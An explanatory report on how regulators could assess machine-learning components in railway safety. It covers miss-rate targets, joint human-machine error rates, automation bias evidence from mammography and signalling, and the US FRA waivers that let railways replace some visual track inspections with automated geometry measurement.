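A manufacturer could fairly object that ordinary software has never had to pass such a test. ERA explains in its *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (2022) that the numerical targets are for random hardware failures, such as a component burning out, which engineers can estimate from records of similar components. A mistake in software is a systematic fault. Every copy contains it, and it causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances arise. For systematic faults, the European Commission requires safety and quality processes that match the target and follow "commonly acknowledged relevant standards". Car makers make the same distinction, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). They calculate failure rates for hardware, but they control software faults with non-statistical measures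 that depend on the integrity level.

A frozen model's errors are systematic in this sense, since a picture that causes a miss on one train will cause it on every train with the same version. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the $10^{-9}$ target does not apply to the model and that a suitable development process is enough. This argument is strong, so nobody should use the 600 years as proof that regulators can never approve a learned model.

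Relying on procedures works only if suitable standards exist and following them gives good reason to think that the model is right. Erskine and Milburn reported in 2019 that the guidance in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, advised against using AI above safety integrity level 1. In 2023 EPSF found no requirements on machine learning in the French interoperability specifications or national rules. For road vehicles, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that ISO 8800 sets out methods for AI without distinguishing between integrity levels, so following it does not show that a company's process is strict enough for the most dangerous functions. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a more detailed standard, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still under development, and that existing laws and standards did not yet provide clear guidelines for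 safety-critical uses on railways.

Better standards will help, especially if they cover the training data as thoroughly as the code. But they could not give checkers a written description of the correct output for every picture. Process evidence is so convincing for ordinary software mainly because checkers have a written description of what the software should do.

The manufacturer can also argue that the law often allows a lower target. According to ERA, companies can follow a recognised code of practice or compare the new system with a similar one that has proved safe, instead of using the numerical targets. The European Commission also accepts a lower target if other barriers would prevent the accident, or if the country can maintain its existing level of safety without the stricter one.

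The obvious benchmark for a driverless train is a human driver. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, examine this comparison in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*. They point out that a machine takes over only some of the driver's cognitive functions and that few published measurements exist for the hardest one, detecting obstacles. They therefore compile the available data on drivers' reaction times and distances to the obstacle for different speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts. If drivers miss many small, dark obstacles, the machine may have a much easier target than $10^{-9}$, but the company would still have to measure the machine on such obstacles to show that it does at least as well.

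### From a safety target to a single picture

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues observe that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, far short of what the hazard rates for the safety integrity levels (SILs) require. The gap is alarming, but the two measures are not directly comparable, because accuracy is usually the share of pictures a model gets right, while a hazard rate counts dangerous failures per hour. A mistake on one picture may do no harm if the camera takes another a moment later.

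Pai shows how to get from one figure to the other, using a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the learned part to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. This is a modest target, because pilots are also supposed to look out for the signs and the system is only an extra layer of protection. On the approach to a sign, the model examines twelve pictures, and simple rule-based software confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least six of them. The system therefore fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more. If $p$ is the chance of a miss in one picture and the pictures are independent, the probability of failure is

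$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

With $p = 0.1$ this comes to about 1 in 20,000, four times better than the target. The limit is $p \approx 0.124$. A model that misses one picture in ten could therefore be good enough for this job, even though that error rate is far higher than $10^{-9}$. Pai also calculates that a company would need about 26,400 independent samples to estimate the model's error rate closely enough, which it could realistically collect.

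However, twelve pictures taken fractions of a second apart are not independent. If the sign is dirty or the sun is behind it, the model may well miss it in all of them. In the extreme case, where the model detects a sign either in every picture or in none, the system fails at one sign in ten instead of one in 20,000. Pai uses the formula only to set requirements and says that companies must not use it to verify that a model meets them. For that, they have to test the model on realistic sequences of pictures.

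Redundancy has the same weakness. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) assess a design for slow, driverless freight trains. They work up from single detection channels to three independent two-channel modules whose results go to a voter. Their results suggest that high confidence in the detection function is possible even with realistic uncertainties in the machine learning.

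That confidence depends on how independent the modules are. If two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and the train brakes when either reports one, they will both miss one in a million, provided their misses are unrelated. But if one miss in a hundred has a cause that affects both, such as fog, they will both miss about 11 in a million. An architecture diagram cannot show how often this happens, so the company has to test the detectors together in fog.

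### What a new version can inherit

It is also too harsh to assume that each monthly version starts from nothing, because a new version usually does the same job as the old one and shares much of its training data. Assessors can account for this with Bayesian methods, stating their initial confidence in the software and adjusting it as results come in. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists the past behaviour of similar software among the evidence they can use. However, too much initial confidence will leave an assessor overconfident in the final result. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, guard against this by considering a range of starting assumptions and calculating the worst-case probability that the software will run without failure in future.

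Engineers cannot determine mathematically how similar two versions of a model are. After changing ordinary software, they can list the altered lines and argue that the rest still works as before. Retraining can alter every setting in a neural network at once, so they cannot make the same argument. The company can instead run both versions on the same recorded obstacles and compare the results. If the new version detects everything the old one did, some of the evidence for the old version also applies to the new one. Much less of it applies if the engineers used those recordings to train the new version, and the comparison does not cover obstacles that nobody noticed when the recordings were made.

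The company also has to know that there is a new version. Lee and colleagues warn that when an AI application depends on another firm's model, that firm may update it without notice, so the safety case may no longer describe the version in use. They are writing mainly about large language models, and a railway company that buys a crack finder can require a frozen model in the contract. For companies that do update their models, they propose safety cases that link each claim to current measurements, though their example is a government system for evaluating tenders.

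The manufacturer's arguments remove the need for 600 years of driving, and often for anything close to $10^{-9}$ from the model itself, but the model still has to be measured. Pai expects aviation regulators to require both a rigorous development process and a numerical target for learned components, which is more than they ask of ordinary software. The same combination makes sense for railways. For the crack camera, the target would be a maximum share of missed cracks, with a separate limit for faint cracks in poor light. Each version would have to meet both limits on rails whose true condition the company had established without the camera.

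## How safe are the human operator and the machine together?

Even a carefully measured miss rate for the crack camera describes only the machine working by itself. The company will have a separate record for the operator, showing that she passed her course and kept her certificate up to date. A regulator could be satisfied with both records and still not know how many cracks the operator and camera miss together, because neither record shows how often she finds a crack the camera missed or dismisses a correct flag.

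The joint miss rate takes both into account. It is the share of real hazards that the human operator and the machine together fail to act on. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, use a formula of this kind for doctors who look for breast cancer on X-ray pictures with a computer's help. Adapted to the railway, it reads

$$
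\begin{aligned}
\text{joint miss rate} ={} & P(\text{machine misses}) \times P(\text{person misses} \mid \text{machine missed}) \\
& + P(\text{machine flags}) \times P(\text{person rejects} \mid \text{machine flagged})
\end{aligned}
$$

The vertical bar means "given that", and all four probabilities refer to real defects only.

### Ten thousand defects

Suppose a track inspector looks through all the camera's pictures, with the system's flags marked on them, and decides where to send a crew. Without the system she would miss 20% of the defects, and the system misses 5%. If her misses were independent of the system's, and a crew went out whenever either of them reported a defect, 5% × 20% = 1% of defects would be missed.

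But suppose that with the flags in front of her she finds only one in five of the defects that the system left unmarked, and that she wrongly rejects 3% of the correct flags. The joint miss rate is then

$$0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.03 = 0.04 + 0.0285 = 6.85\%$$

| Arrangement | Missed out of 10,000 defects |
|---|---|
| Track inspector without the system | 2,000 |
| Both, if their misses were unrelated and either could send a crew | 100 |
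| Both, as the track inspector works in practice | 685 |
| System alone, with a crew sent to every flag | 500 |

The pair misses far fewer defects than the track inspector alone, but nearly seven times as many as in the paper estimate. It also misses more than the system alone, because the inspector finds 100 defects that the system missed but rejects 285 that it had found. She may still be worth having, since she spares the crews many wasted trips. The joint miss rate doesn't include this benefit, so a regulator would also want to see figures for false alarms.

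These figures are invented, but the pattern is familiar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of many experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks, and combinations tended to do well where the people were already better than the AI. An average over such different tasks cannot predict how one track inspector will do, but it is a good reason not to assume that adding a person makes an accurate machine safer.

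The formula also helps a company decide what to improve. If better pictures of each flagged site halved the track inspector's wrong rejections, the joint miss rate would fall to 5.4%. To get the same result, the supplier would have to cut the system's own miss rate from 5% to just over 3%. A better machine can also make the pair perform worse. If the supplier cut the system's miss rate from 5% to 4.5%, and the track inspector then trusted the system so much that she stopped looking at unmarked pictures, the joint miss rate would rise to 7.4%.

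The maintenance planner sees only the system's list, so she is in a weaker position than this track inspector. EPSF assumes that a human operator cannot catch what the machine leaves out, which means the planner's probability of missing an unflagged defect is 100%. If she also rejects 3% of correct flags, the joint miss rate is 7.85%, and even a perfect planner could not bring it below the machine's own 5%. The machine's miss rate therefore needs as firm a guarantee as it would if no human operator were involved.

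### Hard cases are hard for both

There are two reasons why a person might find so few of the defects that a machine misses, and they call for different remedies. One is that the same defects are difficult for both. Strigini and colleagues express this as

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P_M \times P_H + \operatorname{cov}(P_M, P_H)$$

where $P_M$ and $P_H$ are the chances that the machine and the person miss a defect. The covariance measures how far these chances rise and fall together from one defect to the next. It is zero if defects that are difficult for the machine are no harder than average for the person, and negative if the two are good at different things.

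Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 defects are faint. The system misses 32% of the faint defects and 2% of the others, or 5% overall. The track inspector, working without the flags, misses 65% of the faint defects and 15% of the others, or 20% overall. Both miss 1,000 × 0.32 × 0.65 = 208 of the faint defects and 9,000 × 0.02 × 0.15 = 27 of the others. The total is 235, more than twice the 100 in the paper estimate, even though the system and the inspector have not influenced each other.

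The track inspector therefore misses 47% of the 500 defects that the system misses, compared with 20% of all defects. For her to miss 80% of them, as in the first example, the system's presence would have to make her search less well. This is the second reason, and separating it from the first requires an experiment.

### When the computer marked nothing

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) describe such an experiment in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. An earlier British trial had tested a program that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Fifty practitioners read 180 cases with and without the marks, and on average the marks made no significant difference. But the program missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show how people react to a miss.

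The researchers therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, half of them with cancer. The program had correctly marked 10 of the 30 cancers, marked 11 only in the wrong place, and left the other nine unmarked. Twenty readers, who all knew the program from the earlier trial, reviewed the cases with its marks. They did so badly that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too difficult. To find out, they gave the same cases without marks to 19 other readers.

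| Cancers | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked (9) | 21% | 46% |

Both reasons show up in these results. The readers without marks missed only 10% of the cancers that the program had found but about 43% of those it had missed (combining the last two rows), so the cancers that were difficult for the program were also difficult for people. The readers with marks missed about 61% of the cancers that the program had missed. Six of the 30 were probably invisible on the X-rays, but leaving them out changes the shares only a little, to about 38% without marks and 53% with them.

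The experiment was not randomized, because the researchers planned the second group of readers only after seeing the first group's results. They had also included a disproportionate number of the program's failures in the set. Earlier evaluations had found that the program marked around 90% of cancers. At that rate, the extra misses among the other 10% would raise the overall miss rate by less than two percentage points, which helps explain why the larger trial detected no harm. The difference for correctly marked cancers was not statistically significant, but if it is real, it matters more than the other two differences, because most cancers in practice are correctly marked.

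The readers' answers to a questionnaire are perhaps more worrying for a regulator. Only ten returned it, but four of them believed the program had missed the usual proportion of cancers, when it had missed two thirds. Five found its marks more useful than before, because there were fewer distracting ones. A railway company that relies on its staff to notice when a model has drifted might get similarly misleading feedback.

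The program is more than twenty years old, so its accuracy is only of historical interest, but the readers' behaviour is still relevant. A newer study from Germany and the Netherlands, published in *Radiology* and reported by Inside Precision Medicine, found that radiologists who read mammograms with AI support may also come to favour the machine's suggestions and read less accurately as a result. Their task is close to that of a track inspector who looks through marked pictures for rare defects. The effect on railways is therefore probably in the same direction, but its size can't be inferred from the study because it depends on the pictures, the machine, and how often a defect appears.

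### Why people search less

When operators make worse decisions with a machine's help, engineers and managers often blame complacency, meaning that the operator has become too comfortable to check properly. The usual remedy is more training. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, consider complacency too simple an explanation. In their research, a computer program influenced people reading mammograms even when they reported that they did not trust it.

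They describe several other ways in which a machine can lead people to miss more. A reader may stop searching before she has covered the whole picture. She may notice a doubtful spot but decide it is harmless because the machine has not marked it. Or she may unknowingly become less cautious and wait for the machine's marks before deciding. False alarms can also make her miss more, because of the extra work rather than misplaced trust. When a supplier makes a machine more sensitive, it usually raises more false alarms, and a person who has to check them all has less time and attention for the rest of the picture.

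Searching unflagged pictures less can even be a reasonable choice. Suppose one rail picture in 1,000 shows a defect, and the system misses 5% of defects and raises few false alarms. About one unflagged picture in 20,000 then contains a defect. A track inspector who spots one in five of these has to look at 100,000 unflagged pictures to find each extra defect, which takes nearly 28 hours at one second per picture. If the supplier halves the system's misses, the time doubles. It would be unfair to blame the inspector for turning to the flagged pictures, where she finds defects far more often, because the company designed a job in which carefully searching the rest almost never reveals a defect.

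Alberdi and colleagues call it an "error of omission" when people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and an "error of commission" when they follow a wrong warning. Auditors can easily confuse the two. A company can show that its staff correctly reject false alarms, which is evidence about errors of commission, and still know nothing about errors of omission, such as missing a cracked rail that the machine didn't flag.

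Some decisions improve with a machine's help while others get worse, so an average can hide both. In the mammography trial, the program reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by others. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) later examined how to tell the helped decisions from the hindered ones. For the crack camera, a company could begin by reporting the joint miss rate separately for faint and obvious cracks, and for experienced and new staff.

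### Signallers who sit back

Railways have used automation beside human operators for decades, most visibly in signalling. In Britain, Automatic Route Setting (ARS) uses the timetable to choose each train's path and settles conflicts when trains need the same track. It follows written rules and does not learn. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested how ARS affects the signallers who supervise it in *Impact of Automation*.

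Six experienced signallers from a large London signal box each worked three half-hour sessions in a training simulator. In one session they set every route by hand. In another, simple automation sent all trains along fixed paths unless the signaller intervened, and in the third they had ARS. Fifteen minutes into each session, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. They recorded what the signallers were doing and asked them every two minutes to rate their workload from 1 to 9.

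| | By hand | Fixed paths | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Workload before the closure | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

ARS was better on both measures, and its scores varied least between signallers. This is good evidence in favour of automation, even from only six people. But workload with ARS more than doubled when the platform closed, a steeper rise than in the other sessions. The signallers had also spent about six minutes in every fifteen sitting back and watching the screens, compared with about twenty seconds when they worked by hand. When the disruption came, they had to work out what was happening and take over part of the job.

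The signallers also used reminders to control ARS, which they could not instruct directly. A reminder is a safety device that a signaller places on a piece of track to prevent anyone from sending a train there. The signallers used reminders much more with ARS than in the other sessions, partly to force the software to make the right decision. An inspector who read only the procedure for reminders would not learn that staff also use them this way.

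This experiment could not show whether signallers who sat back would miss a hazard, because the score measured punctuality and a separate interlocking prevented conflicting routes whatever the signaller or ARS did. Balfe and colleagues also point out that signallers normally work for several hours, so half an hour cannot show the effects of a long shift. The results apply to railways better than the medical ones do, but they concern workload and attention, not the joint miss rate. An air traffic study that Balfe and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring that rate. It found that experienced controllers did better with software that warned of conflicts between aircraft, but only if the software found every conflict.

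After their simulator work, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson studied trust in automation at work by observing experienced staff in four signalling centres for 90 minutes each (*Understanding is key*). Their earlier research suggested that ARS was so complex that signallers had difficulty understanding and working with it. If signallers have this difficulty with software that follows written rules, they will probably find a learned model even harder to predict.

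A driver who supervises an automatic train may have long stretches with little to do, and too little work can harm performance as much as too much. Regulators can't use the signalling results to estimate how often such a driver would miss an obstacle. To estimate that, researchers would have to have the automation overlook an obstacle late in a long, uneventful run, then record whether the driver braked and how soon.

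### What railway staff want from the machine

For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight current and former railway staff recruited through the British train drivers' union ASLEF, including drivers, route designers with long driving experience, and union safety staff. Nearly all the interviewees said the railway was not ready to do without drivers, but they liked the idea of technology that helps a driver, especially with reading signs and signals. Some mentioned the head-up displays that show pilots information in their line of sight.

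Eight people from one union cannot represent the industry, and a drivers' union has an interest in keeping drivers. Their preference for assistance also doesn't make it safe. Like someone reading a marked X-ray, a driver whose display highlights signals may look less carefully for any that it fails to highlight.

A retired driver with fifty years' experience said that "the line itself is safe" and that the driver only has to do the job properly. Hunter and colleagues interpret this as great trust in the rest of the railway. Such trust is usually justified, and drivers could hardly work without it, but they may also trust a new machine before it has proved reliable. A member of the union's safety staff pointed out that closing a line also creates a safety risk, because passengers then travel by car. By the same reasoning, a machine that stops trains for too many false alarms could push passengers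 into cars, and railway accident records would not show the resulting harm.

The interviewees disliked explanations that blamed an accident on one person. They saw safety as the product of the whole railway, including its signallers, earthworks and rosters. This fits what Alberdi and colleagues found about complacency. If a driver misses an obstacle that the machine also missed, an investigator could easily write "failure to monitor" in the report and leave the design of the job unchanged.

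### Skills that fall out of use

The interviews also indicate how much a driver has to know. She has to remember where the signals and level crossings are and how fast to enter each station, because a train takes too long to stop for her to rely on sight alone. Hunter and colleagues report that learning a first route typically takes 13 to 18 months. If a machine takes over part of this work, she gets less practice, and her own miss rate may rise.

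*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares bowel examinations done without AI at Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found such growths in a smaller share of patients after the introduction, a sign that using AI may have weakened their skills. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the decline.

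It would be rash to assume a decline of the same size on railways, but they should take the possibility of one seriously. The planner has little skill to lose, since she never searched for cracks herself, but track inspectors have more, especially if their company replaces some of their walks with automated inspection, as US regulators have allowed some railways to do. A company that still counts on inspectors to find 80% of defects when the camera breaks down, or when snow puts the track outside the camera's scope of use, may be relying on a figure from before the camera arrived. The formula's figures for the person can go out of date, as can those for the machine.

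Railways have ways to maintain operators' skills. They normally use the simulator from the ARS experiment to train new signallers and to refresh and assess the skills of experienced ones. A company could require signallers to do regular sessions without ARS, or track inspectors to make regular walks without having seen the camera's results.

### EPSF's conditions, compared with the evidence

When a system advises a human operator, EPSF asks for a statement of the system's expected accuracy and for further safeguards. Depending on the model, each output may come with a level of confidence, and the operator should be able to understand why the system produced it. The operator also needs training in how the system works and its limits, and other ways to confirm or reject its analysis. The company should also find ways to remind the operator that the system, although efficient, can be wrong.

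Most of this concerns the second half of the formula, where the machine has flagged something. A confidence level or an explanation can help a planner judge a flag, but she gets neither for a crack that the machine missed. EPSF expects her to use the other means of checking "in case of doubt", but a missing flag gives her no reason to doubt. The company could reduce this problem by also listing the pictures that the system almost flagged, although this would not help with cracks that the model classifies as sound rail with high confidence.

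Reminders are unlikely to be enough either. Alberdi and colleagues describe laboratory experiments by Skitka and others in which students monitored simulated aircraft instruments with an automated aid. The researchers told them that the aid was not completely reliable but that all the other instruments were. The students had a warning and a fully reliable way to check the aid, much as EPSF recommends. Many still followed the aid when it was wrong, and students with the aid were more likely to make errors than students without it. Students have less training and less at stake than railway staff, but pilots had already made similar errors in a simulated flight.

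EPSF also asks for a description of how the person and the system interact in normal and degraded operation, including everything the system displays. This requirement could be more useful to an inspector than the reminders, because the order in which people see things matters. Strigini and colleagues distinguish between a procedure in which the reader examines the picture alone, then reviews her judgement in the light of the machine's marks, and one in which she sees the picture and the marks together. The first protects her judgement better, but it takes longer, and readers may slip into the second without noticing. The mammography readers were told to look at the films first, but the marks still seem to have influenced them.

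A railway company could enforce the order by having the software hide its flags until the track inspector has recorded her own findings. She would then have to search every picture with full attention, and the company would lose most of the labour savings it hoped for. Hiding the flags on only a random sample of pictures would preserve more of those savings. It would also keep her in practice, and any missed defects she found would let the company correct some of the wrong labels in its database. But if only one unmarked picture in 20,000 contains a defect, even a large sample will include very few defects, so the company would also need tests seeded with known defects to get a usable estimate of the joint miss rate.

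## What happened when US railways were allowed to replace some human track inspections?

Since 2018, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US railway regulator, has been deciding how far machines can replace human inspectors in checking track. Its rules normally require an inspector to examine faster and busier main lines twice a week, on foot or from a slow-moving vehicle. A railway company can freely add automated inspections, but it needs a waiver (permission to depart from a rule) to cut visual inspections.

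### What the equipment measures

A track geometry measurement system checks whether the rails are where they should be. Optical and inertial sensors on a rail vehicle measure the gauge (the distance between the rails), the difference in height between them, and any twists, dips or sideways bends. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's 2021 report to Congress, *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs*, the equipment measures gauge to within 0.04 inches, or about a millimetre. A track inspector with good hand tools is probably accurate to about three millimetres. Newer systems need no crew and can ride on ordinary freight trains.

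But a track inspector looks at more than geometry. The Association of American Railroads (2025), the industry body that asked for the latest waiver, accepts that people are better at judging vegetation and parts such as turnouts, where one track branches from another. The track inspectors' union, quoted in The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, adds cracked rails, rotten ties (sleepers) and shifting stone under the track to this list. It also says that people can spot several small defects that together might derail a train, even if the machine might detect no problem.

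The system measures a distance and compares it with a written limit, which doesn't require a learned model, and anyone who doubts the result can check it on site with a gauge. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) associates machine learning with the wider range of inspection tools, which includes cameras that photograph the track. The regulator considered the newer tools not yet proven to be as accurate or reliable as visual inspection. BNSF, one of the largest freight railways, included optical tests in its trial, but the regulator focused the trials on geometry.

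The American case is therefore of little help in assessing a system like the crack camera, which has no written limit to compare its pictures with. It is more useful as an example of how a regulator can divide work between people and machines. It does share one problem with the crack camera. BNSF planned to use the machine's geometry data to decide where its track inspectors should look, so other kinds of defects could go unrecorded where the geometry was good.

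### Trials, refusals and a lawsuit

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) approved BNSF's trial in September 2018, on about 1,350 miles of track in Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming. In each phase BNSF ran more automated inspections and fewer visual ones, and it had to meet a defect target before starting the next phase. For the last phase, the FRA (2018) set a limit of 4.6 "unprotected red tags" per 100 miles, 34% below the baseline, which must have been about seven. The D.C. Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge to the approval. Five other large freight companies also began trials.

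Besides using the companies' figures, the regulator's staff inspected the track at the start of each trial, ran their own measurement cars over it, and checked reported defects on the ground. By November 2021, no derailment related to track geometry had occurred on any of the test territories. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the whole US had only 382 reportable track-caused derailments in 2020, and a derailment caused by rotten ties would not have counted.

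The regulator also learned less about human inspectors from the trials than it had hoped. The companies planned to finish in 12 to 18 months but took 18 to 32. CSX, which ran the longest trial, never reduced its visual inspections below the normal twice a week, so its trial provided no evidence about what happens when people inspect less often.

In January 2021 BNSF received a five-year waiver for its trial territory and its route between Chicago and Los Angeles. It soon asked to add two more territories. The regulator refused in March 2022 because an advisory committee of companies, unions and others was still trying to agree on a national approach. It also turned down a similar request from Norfolk Southern that year.

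BNSF sued, and the Fifth Circuit appeals court annulled the refusal. In *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2023) wrote that the regulator had "barely articulated any basis at all" for its decision. The regulator refused again in June 2023, with a much longer explanation. It pointed out that automated inspection cannot directly detect problems with drainage, vegetation, ties, joint bars (which connect lengths of rail), switches and crossings. BNSF replied that the two visual inspections it still had to carry out each month would deal with some of these problems.

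The court also overturned the second refusal and ordered the regulator to expand the waiver. Smith (2024) explained in *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration* that the law requires a waiver to be consistent with railway safety, but the regulator had demanded proof that it would improve safety. The regulator had also considered the same blind spots in 2021, approved the first waiver anyway, and never explained why it now saw them differently. Finally, the court held that BNSF had met the conditions for expansion in the regulator's 2021 letter. Judge Graves agreed that the refusal was badly reasoned, but objected that the order gave too little weight to the regulator's safety expertise.

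The regulator lost mainly because it had not explained its decisions well and had written conditions that the court read as a promise, so the ruling does not show that fewer visual inspections are safe. A regulator that approves a trial would do well to state beforehand which results would justify expanding it, including results for defects the machine cannot measure. The advisory group offered no help with this, as it met 11 times and closed in March 2024 without agreement.

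### What the 2025 waiver allows

In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads asked for a waiver that all its members could use. It argued, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Notice of Petition for Waiver of Compliance* (2025), that the change would find defects earlier, expose fewer track inspectors to injury and make operations more efficient. On 5 December the regulator granted part of the request for five years and opened the waiver to all railways, including commuter lines. The decision letter from the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), in docket FRA-2025-0059, is stricter than the proposal on nearly every point:

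| | Industry's request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry inspections | Once a month | Once a month |
| Time to deal with a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to deal with a severe geometry defect | 48 hours | Immediately |
| If defects exceed the limits | Normal visual inspections return after two months | Normal visual inspections return the next week |

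The difference in the frequency of visual inspections matters most for defects that only a person can find. If inspections are evenly spaced, a new defect is present for half the interval, on average, before anyone could see it. That is less than two days with two inspections a week and three and a half days with one. With two a month, it would have been more than a week.

A trained employee must also review the machine's data and can dismiss a reading that is clearly wrong, such as a sudden jump in gauge where the rails cross at a turnout. The company must treat every other reading outside the limits as a defect and measure it on the track. The 24 hours begin only when the employee has validated the data, and the regulator asks for this to happen "promptly" but sets no deadline. The regulator's list of data for the monthly reports doesn't include dismissed readings, although wrongly dismissing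 a real defect adds to the joint miss rate.

The limits are 20 geometry defects per 1,000 miles tested, of which one may be severe. US track is divided into classes with different speed limits, and a defect counts as severe if trains would have to slow down by two or more classes for the track to comply. A company that exceeds either limit must go back to two visual inspections a week until it meets both again.

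Companies propose how to group their lines for this calculation, and the grouping could hide a bad stretch. If 100 miles of poor track have 12 defects and the other 900 miles of the group have eight, the whole group just meets the first limit. A company could also impose a temporary speed restriction before the measuring train arrives and lift it afterwards, because many defects would count as acceptable at the lower speed. To prevent this, the regulator forbids lifting the restriction without a repair.

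Each month the company reports its defect rates, how far it has reduced visual inspections, and any inspections it missed. It lists every defect and whether a person or the machine found it. It also lists every derailment, with an analysis of the cause if it was a track problem. The regulator intends to publish these reports with its own analysis. It can withdraw the waiver if a company breaks the conditions or new safety information emerges. It can also pause the waiver for a company that has met every condition, for example after derailments caused by the track or if the regulator's inspectors' findings differ significantly from the company's.

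These conditions are unusually concrete, and other regulators could usefully copy the automatic return to normal inspections. But only geometry defects trigger it. A company with rotting ties could stay within both limits while its track inspectors came half as often. BNSF's 2021 waiver included a measure of how many defects people found by eye. The new waiver requires companies to report those defects but sets no limit on them, so the regulator has to notice a change itself.

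### Did defects fall by 90%?

A FreightWaves opinion column in June 2026 quoted a spokesman for the Association of American Railroads as saying that automated inspection had "in some cases" reduced "track geometry defects by 90 percent". The claim covers only geometry defects in the best cases, and the quotation gives no baseline.

The baseline matters because more frequent testing can produce such a fall by itself. Suppose one new geometry defect appears per 100 miles each month, and crews repair whatever the machine finds. A company that tests once a year will find 12 defects per 100 miles. If it switches to monthly tests, it will find one per 100 miles each time, a fall of 92%, although the track deteriorates as fast as before. The switch is still an improvement, because a defect stays in the track for about two weeks on average instead of six months.

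But the company could have had the same improvement without a waiver, since it may run automated inspections as often as it likes. The court and the regulator agreed that the relevant comparison is between a railway with automated inspection and all its visual inspections, and one with the same automated inspection but fewer visual inspections. Comparing defect rates before and after automation doesn't separate the effect of the machine from the effect of sending people out less often.

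It also leaves out everything the machine does not measure. Imagine a line with 100 unrepaired geometry defects and 100 of other kinds. Automation reduces the geometry defects to ten. The company halves its visual inspections, so the other defects stay in the track twice as long and their number rises to 200. The line now has 210 defects instead of 200, and the claim of a 90% reduction in geometry defects is still correct. The example exaggerates the increase in other defects, because it assumes that crews repair each one as soon as an inspector sees it. A tie that rots over several years also gets little worse in a few extra days, though a loose joint might get much worse.

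The industry's claim that automated inspection found 200 times more defects than people in one test has a similar weakness. BNSF reported 4.54 defects per 100 miles for the machine and 0.01 for manual inspection, or one defect in 10,000 miles. That rate would be remarkably low if it included every bad tie and loose joint. BNSF was probably counting only geometry defects, which the machine measures far better than a person in a moving vehicle can.

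According to Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), the track inspectors' union claims that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and that the other 74% need a person. If these percentages refer to the types of defect listed in the rules, they do not measure how common or dangerous each type is, so the union's figure and the industry's could both be right.

### More machines, but the same number of people?

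The unions don't object to the machines. The track inspectors' union wants companies to run them more often than the regulator requires and to keep every visual inspection. SMART-TD (2025), which represents train crews and other transport workers, called the industry's original request "a dangerous retreat".

The industry replies that visual inspections continue under the waiver and that inspectors can now go where they are most useful. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* identifies these places as switches, rail joints and crossings between two tracks. This division of work is sensible because the machine is weak at inspecting them. But the waiver does not require it, and a company may cut the inspection hours instead of reassigning them.

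Keeping every visual inspection would not guarantee safety either. In 2021 an Amtrak train derailed near Joplin, Montana, and three people died. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* reported that federal investigators partly blamed worn rail and other track defects, which BNSF's track inspector had probably missed because of his workload. If a machine measured the track geometry, an inspector could have more time to look for other defects, provided the company did not give him more miles to cover.

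Part of the dispute is about who can see the data. When BNSF asked to extend its older waiver beyond January 2026, it cited "substantial improvements" in defect rates, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Notice of Petition for Extension of Waiver of Compliance* (2025). The Transportation Trades Department, an alliance of transport unions, objected in its letter *TTD Urges FRA To Deny BNSF Request to Waive Track Inspection Requirements* (2025) that the public had little or no data to check this claim. The track inspectors' union had requested the underlying documents under freedom of information law, but the regulator had not produced them. The alliance opposes any cut in visual inspections, but it described the reporting conditions of the new national waiver as the minimum for any such programme.

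### The first months of use

CSX planned to start using the waiver on 1 July 2026, on more than 4,500 miles of track. A FreightWaves column listed CSX's equipment as nine autonomous boxcars, two traditional geometry cars and one system mounted on a locomotive. The column contains no results.

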